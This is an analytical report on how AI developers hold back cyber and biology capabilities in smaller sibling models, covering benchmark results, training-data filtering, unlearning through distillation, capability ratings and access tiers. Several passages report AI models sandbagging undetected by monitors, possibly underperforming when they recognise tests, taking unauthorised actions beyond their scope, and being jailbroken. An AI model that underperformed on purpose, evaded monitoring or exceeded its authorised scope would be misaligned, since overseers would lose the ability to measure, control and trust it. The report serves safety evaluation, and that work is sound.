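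With safeguards off, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83.1% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. The gap was twice as wide on AISI's expert-level tasks, where Opus 4.7 averaged 48.6% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on those tasks, so Opus 4.7 was not unusually weak for a leading model of that spring.

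Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview in general and would probably have trailed it anyway, so neither gap shows what the training experiment achieved. A proper test would compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the efforts to reduce its cyber skill. Failing that, it would help to know whether Opus 4.7 trailed by more on cyber tasks than on ordinary programming tasks of similar difficulty.

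Claude Opus 4.8 followed on May 28 and scored 78.8% on CyberGym, more than halving the gap with Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) still judged that it did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Some of the narrowing may come from the test, because Anthropic later dropped CyberGym, saying the best models were at or near the maximum score.

Anthropic describes two of its later general-release models differently. It says any cyber skill in Claude Sonnet 5 probably emerges from the model's general capabilities and not from targeted training. Similarly, the system card for Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, says Anthropic "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks. Not deliberately training a skill is a weaker measure than trying to reduce it. Opus 5's training on ordinary coding work could still have included security problems, and the statement doesn't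 suggest that Anthropic tried to undo what the model learned from them.

### Close at finding flaws, far behind at exploiting them

Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its predecessor and with Mythos 5, all with safeguards off. The results show how much cyber skill a model can gain without targeted training.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any progress | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
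| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: runs with any progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: runs with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In OSS-Fuzz, the model gets an entry point into an open-source program and no hint about where a flaw might be. It has to find a flaw and exploit it as fully as it can. Causing a memory-safety crash earns the lowest mark, and taking control of the program's execution earns the highest. The test covers about 830 entry points in 228 projects. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 made some progress on nearly the same number of entry points, but Mythos 5 produced three times as many complete exploits. The exploit counts are small, so the ratio is uncertain.

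The Firefox test gives firmer evidence because it has 250 runs per model and many more successes. The model starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model found, chooses one that looks usable, and tries to turn it into an exploit that copies a secret file. Among runs where the model made any progress, Mythos 5 completed the exploit in 221 of 225 (98%), Opus 5 in 131 of 218 (60%), and Opus 4.8 in 22 of 172 (13%). The test environment lacks the browser's process sandbox, so even a complete exploit would not be enough to attack a normal copy of Firefox.

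A likely reason Opus 5 writes weaker exploits than Mythos 5 is that ordinary programming offers little practice at writing them. A broad lack of ability would explain the difference less well, because Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many of Anthropic's general tests. The practice explanation assumes that Mythos 5 either had more practice at writing exploits or learned more from the same amount.

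Opus 5 may also be worse at long tasks in general. Anthropic asked both models to plan and run a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. In one run, Opus 5 abandoned part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs. In another, it produced none because it kept getting stuck in elaborate checks of its own work. A model that gets stuck this way could easily find a flaw and then fail to finish the exploit.

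ExploitBench provides some evidence on this explanation, because in half the runs the test software told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. Opus 5 captured an average of 9.62 of the 16 markers of progress without these reminders and 10.14 with them, so giving up too soon lowered its score only slightly on that test. But a reminder to continue wouldn't help a model that is already working hard on the wrong thing, so the protein result could still be relevant.

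The gap between the two models nearly disappeared on simulated company networks, where AISI found early versions of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed one network attack in 8 of 10 attempts. On a network with basic defences, which no model had beaten, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model. On average, though, it completed fewer steps there than the two Mythos models. It failed to complete a third exercise, set in an industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

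These results probably differ from the Firefox results largely because the exercises involve a different type of weakness. AISI builds its networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker has to link many known weaknesses together, which is closer to system administration than to writing a memory exploit for a browser. So omitting targeted cyber training seems to have left Opus 5 weaker at a specialised part of attacking, but still able to do serious damage by other means. AISI concluded that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if it already had access to them. Anthropic gave Opus 5 cyber safeguards similar to Fable 5's, so leaving out the training did not remove the need for them.

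### How long the gap lasted

Anthropic's strongest model widened its lead in September, when the company reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. That lead ended on September 22, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and reported in its system card that the new model met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card.

Opus 5.5 had improved at nearly everything else too. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. If Opus 5.5, like Opus 5, had no targeted cyber training, general improvement was enough to close the gap in two months. If it did have such training, we can't tell from its scores how much each contributed.

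The stronger line moved ahead again in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws in a test, while Opus 5.5, with safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. Opus 5.5 missed nearly twice as many. Either model's training data could have included descriptions of some of these flaws, so the gap might be different on unknown flaws.

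Smaller models also improve quickly, although the smallest remain far behind. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's model for quick, repetitive work, achieved arbitrary code execution in 4 of 410 runs on known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine with its cyber safeguards off. In a second test, of multi-stage cyber operations, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of the challenges and Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, but an early version of Haiku 5.5 managed only 3.3%.

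The description of the second test matches CyScenarioBench. In results published in July, Sonnet 5 completed 3.3% of its challenges and Mythos 5 completed 47.0%. If the challenges are the same, Anthropic's mid-range model went from 3.3% to 46.1% in one generation, nearly matching Mythos 5, the company's strongest model in June. Haiku 5.5, at 3.3%, may be too weak for long attacks. When a capability is missing only because a model is weak, the developer can't count on the next version lacking it too.

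Anthropic has reported more success with a different kind of capability. While training Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it limited gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimising low-level code for AI chips and improving the architecture of language models. According to Help Net Security, the company says these skills stayed roughly level with those of a sibling model, Opus 5.5, while related skills such as agentic coding (programming work that a model carries out over many steps) were unaffected. The restricted skills are narrow, and a model can be an excellent programmer without being good at them. Anthropic also claims only to have held them at Opus 5.5's level, which is much easier than removing them.

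### Separable knowledge and by-products of wanted skills

Holding back targeted practice can delay a skill without preventing it. Suppose a model's score for writing exploits is a hypothetical 0.6 times its general coding ability, plus whatever it gains from targeted practice. Without that practice, the score is lower but still rises as general coding ability improves.

| Model | General coding ability | Gain from practice | Exploit score |
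|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| Sibling without the practice | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Later sibling without the practice | 100 | 0 | 60 |

Leaving exploit practice out of the smaller model's training halves its score at first. About two generations later, a model that is better at coding reaches the original score without that practice. To prevent this, the developer would have to weaken the link between coding ability and skill at exploits, but much of that link consists of abilities customers want, such as reading unfamiliar code and testing a theory about why it fails. OpenAI's transfer study relied on the same link.

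Knowledge is easier to leave out when few legitimate users need it. A chemistry student, a nurse and a programmer can all get good help from a model that was never trained on how to grow a particular dangerous virus. The model will be less useful to a virologist who asks about that virus, but most of its other abilities don't depend on those facts.

Tests of Opus 5 show that biology contains both kinds of capability. One test, VCT, consists of detailed questions about laboratory work with viruses. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 0.59, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5, 0.47 for Opus 4.8 and an average of 0.221 for human experts. A model that had never been trained on technical virology would probably do much worse, because it couldn't work out every laboratory detail from general intelligence alone.

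In another test, the model receives RNA sequences with numerical scores but isn't told where the sequences come from or what the scores measure. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score well. Opus 5's average performance was above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants with experience in machine learning and biology. Success depends mainly on analysing data and building good predictive models, so removing every dangerous virology paper from the training data would probably have little effect on performance in this test.

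So even in biology, data filtering might remove only some of the help a model could give an attacker. It is best suited to facts and procedures that a person would otherwise have to look up or learn from a specialist, and less suited to general scientific skill, which a developer has strong reasons to improve.

### What filtering the training data can do

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data with different amounts of filtering. The models were otherwise alike, so differences between them show the effect of the filtering.

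The filter first searched for a list of technical terms to flag documents that might concern biological threats. This step took little computation, and most documents needed no further checks. A trained classifier then selected which of the flagged documents to remove. The filtering used only a small fraction of the computation needed to train the models.

The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for biological threat knowledge, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then trained the models on biothreat text to try to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Safeguards added after a model's initial training failed at least ten times sooner.

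Whether knowledge is missing or only suppressed matters even for a model that the developer keeps on its own servers. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, and one successful jailbreak can expose it. If further training on the subject restores the knowledge only slowly, most of it was probably missing from the weights, so no prompt could have extracted it.

But a prompt can also supply the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues put relevant information in the prompt, as a search tool might do, the filtered models could use it. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to understand them. A developer that filtered a small model and then connected it to the open web could lose much of the benefit. The developer would need to control what the search tool returns or use a system-level safeguard to detect dangerous requests.

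This weakness is even more serious for cyberattacks. A person looking for a flaw normally has a copy of the target software and can give the model its source code. The tests of exploit writing supply the code, and some also supply the patch or a crash to start from. A filter that removed published exploits might make the model slower to recognise a standard technique, but it couldn't remove the information about the target, which comes with the task.

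Filtering also discards useful material, because harmless documents far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a million are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly removing 1% of the rest. It misses 50 dangerous documents and removes 9,990 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of the documents it removes are harmless. A stricter filter that catches 99% but wrongly removes 5% misses only 10 dangerous documents but removes 49,950 harmless ones.

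In biology, losing the harmless documents closest to dangerous material may be tolerable for a small, general-purpose model. In programming, the harmless documents closest to exploits are about memory errors, secure design and fixing vulnerabilities. A model trained without them might write less secure software, which would also help attackers.

The size of the models limits how far these results extend. A model with 6.9 billion parameters may have trouble inferring missing facts from the remaining training data. A much stronger one might infer more of them from permitted chemistry and biology, or make better use of a single document that the filter missed. A smaller model built for cheap, routine work is closer to the models in the experiment than a company's flagship is.

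### How a teacher could give the knowledge back

Filtering the student's training data is not enough if the student then learns from an unfiltered teacher. The most obvious way for the removed information to return is through the teacher's text. A developer might remove papers about a dangerous technique from the pre-training data and later train the student on thousands of the teacher's answers about microbiology. If a few of those answers explain the technique, they restore what the filter took out, and may explain it more clearly than the papers did.

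As a rough estimate, suppose the developer collects 800,000 answers, as DeepSeek did from R1, and that they average 5,000 tokens, or 4 billion in all. If one token in a thousand belongs to an answer on the filtered subject, the student is trained on 4 million such tokens, about 1% of the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore the knowledge. To reach 300 million, the subject would have to make up 7.5% of the data, which a developer would surely notice.

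This gives some reason for optimism about training on a modest set of answers, though a clear explanation may teach more per token than a mixed collection of papers. There is less reason for optimism about distillation during pre-training, which uses far more text. In the Gemma team's experiment, the student learned from a teacher's probabilities on 500 billion tokens. If 0.1% of such a data set concerned the filtered subject, it would contain 500 million relevant tokens, more than the largest amount O'Brien and colleagues tried.

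A second filter on the teacher's answers would catch most explicit explanations, but not information in the teacher's probabilities for permitted text. For example, a harmless article on growing cells might reach a point where several reagents could come next. A teacher that has read the removed papers may give one reagent a higher probability than a filtered teacher would. The student then learns something about the removed papers from an article that contains none of their text. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise the digit 3 in much this way, but a long laboratory procedure contains far more information than the shape of one digit.

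Subliminal learning is less likely to restore the knowledge, because a student pretrained on filtered data can't have started from the weights of an unfiltered pretrained teacher. But if a developer makes the student by removing parts of the teacher, the student starts with some of the teacher's weights. Those weights may still hold the knowledge, and filtering the student's later training data doesn't remove it.

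*Deep Ignorance* measured none of these routes, because its filtered models did not learn from an unfiltered teacher. A direct test could distil a filtered and an unfiltered teacher into copies of the same filtered student, using the same prompts. The difference between the two students' scores on the removed subject, tested with no documents in the prompt, would show how much knowledge had returned. Running the test with the teachers' text and again with their probabilities would show whether a second filter on the text is enough.

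### Unlearning in the teacher before distillation

A developer could avoid the problem by removing the knowledge from the teacher first. Unlearning alone is a weak method, because brief further training often brings the knowledge back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (June 2025), by Lee, Foote and colleagues, shows that distillation can make the removal last longer.

The researchers first tested unlearning under the best possible conditions. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities, so that it behaved as if it had never learned Korean. When they trained it on Korean again, it quickly regained the ability. Training it to match the English-only model had changed its behaviour but left much of the underlying ability in its weights.

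A student with random starting weights was also trained to match the English-only model. It learned Korean far more slowly than the bilingual model, which had learned to imitate the same teacher but still had Korean in its weights to recover.

The same idea works with a teacher that has merely unlearned something. The developer first suppresses the unwanted ability in the teacher, for example by training it to give useless predictions on that subject. A fresh student then learns from the teacher's outputs, which convey the abilities the teacher still shows but very little of the one hidden in its weights. If someone later tries to teach the student the suppressed subject, it has to learn it nearly from the beginning.

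Starting from random weights is expensive, because the student has to relearn everything useful. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a method called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, which starts the student from a damaged copy of the suppressed teacher. If θ is the set of the teacher's weights after unlearning, the student begins with

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is a set of random weights, β sets the strength of the noise, and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0, the student is an exact copy of the teacher, with all its hidden knowledge. At α = 1, nothing of the teacher remains. At α = 0.6, the student keeps 40% of the value of each weight and adds random noise. The developer then trains this student on the suppressed teacher's probabilities until it recovers the wanted abilities.

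A higher α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but also more of the useful knowledge, so the repair takes longer. This lets a developer choose how much computation to spend on making the removal robust. UNDO gave a better trade-off than the other methods tested, both on English and Korean and on arithmetic. The aim in the arithmetic tests was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

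At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it. UNDO still takes far more computation than ordinary unlearning, but a developer that already plans to distil a smaller model has to do most of that training anyway. The main extra work would be making a copy of the teacher unlearn the subject before it produces the training signal.

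The results on language and arithmetic come from very small models. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, using WMDP, a multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The method again made unlearning harder to reverse, but the model lost some general knowledge. Longer distillation might restore more of it. A commercial teacher is hundreds of times larger than this model, and its knowledge of a subject may be spread across many more contexts that unlearning has to cover.

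A low α may also allow hidden transfer, because it keeps the student close to the teacher's weights, where subliminal learning works best. Lee and colleagues found that more noise makes removal more robust, which fits the idea that distance from the teacher's weights helps. A useful experiment would check whether a student made with a low α relearns the suppressed ability during distillation or merely keeps what the noise failed to erase.

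The arithmetic test resembles cyber skill more closely than the language test does. English and Korean share little vocabulary, so a developer can easily divide the text. Multiplication builds on addition, yet UNDO still separated the two. However, the researchers could label every arithmetic problem as wanted or unwanted, which doesn't work for a long debugging session because a fix and an exploit can share the same steps until near the end.

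A developer could use unlearning to remove only the steps that turn a known flaw into control of the machine. That would match the area where Opus 5 was weakest, and it would leave most of the model's ability to find and repair bugs. The student might still recover the missing steps during later reinforcement learning on programming, which rewards it for solving hard problems and doesn't limit it to what the teacher showed it. The developer would therefore need to test exploit writing after the last stage of training, as well as straight after distillation.

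## How do developers decide what the smaller model may expose?

After training a smaller model, a developer has to judge how dangerous it is and choose safeguards to match. Thorough testing takes outside experts and a lot of computation, so developers often infer the danger from a model they have already tested. OpenAI did this in September 2026 for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and gave both lighter safeguards than Astra. Eight weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol almost matched GPT-6.2 Astra at exploiting recent software flaws.

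### When a smaller model needs its own assessment

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for models at two thresholds, High and Critical. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

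The April 2025 framework applies the full process only to releases that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't addressed in an earlier safeguards report. One of its examples is a distilled model with an unexpectedly large increase in capability. But a developer can't know that an increase is unexpectedly large without testing, so the clause works only if every distilled model gets at least a basic screening.

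Anthropic's policy in 2025 required a comprehensive assessment of a new model if it had at least four times the effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods) of the last fully assessed model, or if six months' worth of further improvements had accumulated since that model. A small model would rarely meet the first condition. Anthropic replaced this version of the policy in February 2026.

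Under the older policy, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at AI Safety Level 3, which adds protections against help with biological and chemical weapons and against theft of the model's weights. Two weeks later, in October 2025, it released the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at Level 2, after testing it and judging its weapons risk to be limited. Google DeepMind has saved effort by using a Pro model's results to assess the weaker Flash model in the same family.

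Google's inference works only when the stronger model is below a threshold, in which case the weaker one probably is too. If the stronger model is above the threshold, as Astra is in cybersecurity, the weaker one could be above or below it. OpenAI therefore needed other evidence to rate Sol and Luna.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol and Luna

Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

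OpenAI evaluated Astra with automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

The evidence for Sol and Luna was thinner, since OpenAI reports only automated cyber tests for them. Sol did better than Luna and about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already rated High. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends ratings, concluded from the evidence as a whole that both were below Critical. The comparison with the previous generation seems to have mattered as much as the comparison with Astra.

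OpenAI publishes numerical indicators for each biology threshold. It ran both sibling models on four tests for the High threshold, most of them about troubleshooting laboratory work.

| Test | High threshold | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology | 31% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 80% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
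| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

Each model passes two of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treats both models as High. This is cautious, especially for Luna, which passes one of its two thresholds by only 2.2 points.

OpenAI then ran the Critical-level tests on GPT-5.6 Sol but not on Luna, because Luna had scored below Sol on every High-level test. Sol was below the Critical thresholds, so Luna presumably was too.

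### Does a lower screening score settle the matter?

The inference about Luna also assumes that a model weaker on the High-level tests is weaker on the Critical-level ones. OpenAI's results for the models that did take the Critical-level tests give some evidence about this.

| Test | Critical threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus shell packaging | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
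| Protein function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| Virus and bacterial DNA (lower is better) | 9.40 or less | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

The models rank differently across the four rows. GPT-6 Sol narrowly leads on two tests, Astra leads by a wide margin on protein function, and the oldest model does best on the last test. Luna could therefore have beaten GPT-5.6 Sol on one or two of these tests despite trailing it on the easier set overall.

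Luna probably still wouldn't have reached a Critical threshold. On the packaging test, where the models come closest to the threshold, their scores are within 0.006 of each other and more than 0.06 below it. On coronavirus cell entry, Luna would have had to beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.32, almost ten times the spread among the three models. OpenAI's conclusion about Luna looks sound, but these margins are better evidence for it than the rule OpenAI used to skip the tests.

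The rule is riskier when the screening gap is small. Suppose that, across many pairs of models, the gap on the screening tests and the gap on the decisive tests are normally distributed with correlation r. If one model trails by d standard deviations on the screening tests, its chance of leading on the decisive ones is

P = Φ(−rd / √(1 − r²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With r = 0.8 and a gap of one standard deviation, the chance is about 9%. With r = 0.5, it is 28%. Doubling the gap reduces these figures to 0.4% and 12%. A rule that asks only whether one model scored lower, and not by how much, ignores the difference.

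A model can also score low for reasons other than weakness. A more cautious model can lose marks by refusing, and OpenAI took two of Astra's four Critical-level scores from a helpful-only version. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, OpenAI's monitors did not detect it. There is no sign that Luna sandbagged, but a screening rule treats a low score as weakness whatever the cause.

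The assumption has weaker support in cybersecurity, where a model can lag behind a stronger one in one ability but match it in another. Anthropic's Opus 5 was far behind Mythos 5 at completing browser exploits, yet about as capable on simulated company networks. OpenAI's automated tests for Sol and Luna mostly measure finding and exploiting flaws in particular software. They provide less evidence about the second route to Critical, a complete attack planned from a general goal.

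Even a good test of complete attacks shows only a model's minimum capabilities. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI, the British institute that ran the network test described earlier, gave this warning about its own results. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into that network, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. A developer can use a successful attack to place a model above a threshold, but to place one below it, the developer has to argue that a better attempt would also have failed. The gap between Sol's and Astra's scores on most cyber tests makes that argument reasonable for Sol but doesn't prove it.

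### The safeguards the siblings received

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and GPT-6 Luna those of GPT-5.6 Luna. The two sets of safeguards differed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards "adapted to each model's capability profile" for Sol, Luna and the mid-priced Terra.

All three models had refusal training. OpenAI also scanned certain conversations and blocked unsafe answers as the model produced them, and it looked for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations. Sol and Terra also had the classifiers that read a model's activations and can pause an answer partway through. OpenAI doesn't name Luna among the models with these classifiers. If OpenAI reused the July arrangement unchanged, GPT-6 Luna runs without them too.

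Astra has additional safeguards. It refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky, and monitoring covers more of those accounts' history. OpenAI also added a second kind of monitor to detect unauthorised actions by the model itself. This monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions whenever Astra uses tools, and can stop the task.

OpenAI describes this second monitor as a safeguard for "Astra-class models", and the July set predates it. The reasoning seems to be that a model with Critical cyber skills could do far more damage by overstepping than one without them. But Astra's siblings don't overstep less. In the message-board test, GPT-6 Sol sometimes took the unauthorised action and Astra never did. A capability rating measures how much damage a model could do, but not how often it would overstep, which developers need to measure separately.

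The monitoring is also expensive, according to OpenAI, and it interrupts legitimate work. It may pause an Astra user's long task even when the task has no obvious connection with cybersecurity. Both problems matter more for a cheap model that people use for quick jobs.

### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

Within days of releasing Sol and Luna, OpenAI had to make another decision about related models. In late September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI still released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol.

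Holding back only the larger model makes sense if the fault is specific to that model, which depends on how the two models were trained. If the smaller model learned from the larger one's outputs, the experiments on hidden traits are a reason to test it for the same fault, even when those outputs look harmless. If the models share only their data and methods, these could still have caused the fault in both. In either case, the developer has to run the scope tests on the smaller model.

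In November, OpenAI released both sizes together and this time gave them the same cyber rating. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports their scores on the internal test in which a model must turn recently disclosed browser flaws into working exploits.

| Model | Released | Success rate | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 31.5% | Critical |
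| GPT-6 Sol | September 22 | 5.5% | High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | 53.5% | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17 | 50.5% | Critical |

Sol's score rose ninefold in eight weeks and passed that of the Astra model OpenAI had been careful with in September. Contamination may explain some of the rise. The flaws became public between June and August, so the training data of a model released in November was more likely to include discussion of them. According to *Path to Astra*, the test covers only 20 flaws, which also makes the exact percentages less reliable. But OpenAI based the Critical rating on more than this test, and the small gap between the two GPT-6.2 models doesn't depend on comparing generations.

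A developer that had carried the High rating over from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol would have been badly wrong, because GPT-6 Sol was below the highest threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol was above it. Customers could see no sign of this change. The Sol name stayed the same, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol both cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

The two models still differ in one rating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra reaches the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, while Sol does not. So a smaller model can catch up in one dangerous skill and stay behind in another, which a single judgement that it is "weaker" would miss.

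OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet to both GPT-6.2 models. It also made their refusals stricter after early tests showed that the models were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges that the new limits restrict some legitimate research into software flaws and leave both models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber work. Mowshowitz credits the company with reporting the jailbreak problem openly and notes that the change only partly fixed it.

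Mowshowitz is less comfortable with the capability tests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on the High-level biology tests and showed more signs of recognising when OpenAI was testing it. He worries that it may have held back. He doubts that either model deserves a Critical rating in biology but isn't sure. If he is right to worry, the problem affects every decision based on a model scoring lower than its predecessor, including the decision to skip Luna's tests.

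### Different access for different users

A developer can set different levels of exposure for different users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers for people who defend computer systems. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general models without the outside filters on cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work.

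OpenAI measured how often each version completes advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outside filters made almost no difference on this test because GPT-5.6 Sol itself declines nearly all such requests. Those refusals are in its weights, so OpenAI had to train another model from it, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to change them. The comparison understates the value of Daybreak Blue. OpenAI intends it for more ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches, which filters can block even when the model would have done it.

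GPT-5.6-Cyber isn't much more skilled than the model it came from. It writes more working exploits on ExploitGym and is better at finding serious new flaws. It does worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, and OpenAI attributes this to shorter, less detailed reports. GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead on ExploitBench when both models have 300 turns, and the gap narrows at 600. So the jump from 2% to 95% is mostly a change in willingness. OpenAI still assessed the new model separately before release and rated it High.

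OpenAI introduced the model's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that the company gave it a different rating, Critical. Researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla classed as high severity. Again, OpenAI could not have inferred the rating from the previous model in the same line.

Defenders had been asking for something like this. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Because a security team has permission to test a system, it asks openly for help with an exploit and may be refused, while an attacker is more likely to disguise the request.

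OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the advanced requests in the Daybreak test but let through 41% of the adversarial cyber prompts in OpenAI's jailbreak test. The two sets of requests differ, and OpenAI designed the jailbreaks to defeat earlier models and ran them without outside filters, so the real difference is surely smaller. Even so, trained refusals seem to have blocked honest users more reliably than determined attackers.

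With access tiers, what a model may expose depends partly on who is asking. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use, limits what they may do and has them sign legal declarations. Since September 1, individuals have also needed hardware security keys, which make a stolen password much less useful. These checks can't prevent an approved user from misusing the model, but they make it easier to identify anyone who does.

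Approved users can also run the smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, through Daybreak Blue with fewer cyber refusals. According to *OpenAI анонсировала GPT-6.2 Cyber и выделяет $25 млн на киберзащиту* (2026), approved customers of Amazon's cloud service can now use them to look for flaws in their own applications, while GPT-6 Cyber requires Daybreak Red.

Critics question how much such tiers achieve when ordinary models improve so quickly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* points out that OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to vetted teams, then two weeks later put the GPT-6.2 models, which have comparable abilities, on general sale. The criticism is fair about ability, but the GPT-6.2 models have strict refusals and filters, whereas GPT-6 Cyber is meant to answer the requests they decline. The restriction on GPT-6 Cyber now depends on those refusals and filters, because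 anyone who gets past them can use similar abilities.

### Should weaker models have lighter safeguards?

Cost is the simplest argument for it. Suppose checking a model's output costs $0.50 per million tokens. This would add about 1% to the $40 OpenAI charges for a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra, but 5% to the $10 it charges for GPT-6.2 Sol. That difference matters to a developer that sells a small model mainly on price and speed.

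A classifier on a weaker model also blocks more harmless requests for each harm it prevents. Suppose that a million requests include 100 dangerous ones, and that a classifier catches 95 of them while wrongly blocking 5,000 harmless requests. If the model could have given effective help with every dangerous request, the classifier blocks about 53 harmless requests for each harm it prevents, compared with about 530 if the model could have helped with only a tenth of them.

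Some users need a less restricted model to fall back on. The GPT-5.6 safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, and OpenAI expected them to get in the way of ordinary users, so it let people in ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Anthropic switches from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 for the same reason. Both arrangements rely on the weaker model being unable to do much harm with a request that the stronger model's safeguards blocked.

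Weaker models may favour defenders. OpenAI found the GPT-5.6 models better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and argued that broad access gives defenders time to repair their systems. GPT-6 Sol's cyber scores fit this pattern of strengths well.

But lighter safeguards matter more if the weaker model is also easier to jailbreak. Developers can roughly combine jailbreak vulnerability and capability by multiplying the share of adversarial cyber prompts that get past a model's refusals by its success rate at writing exploits.

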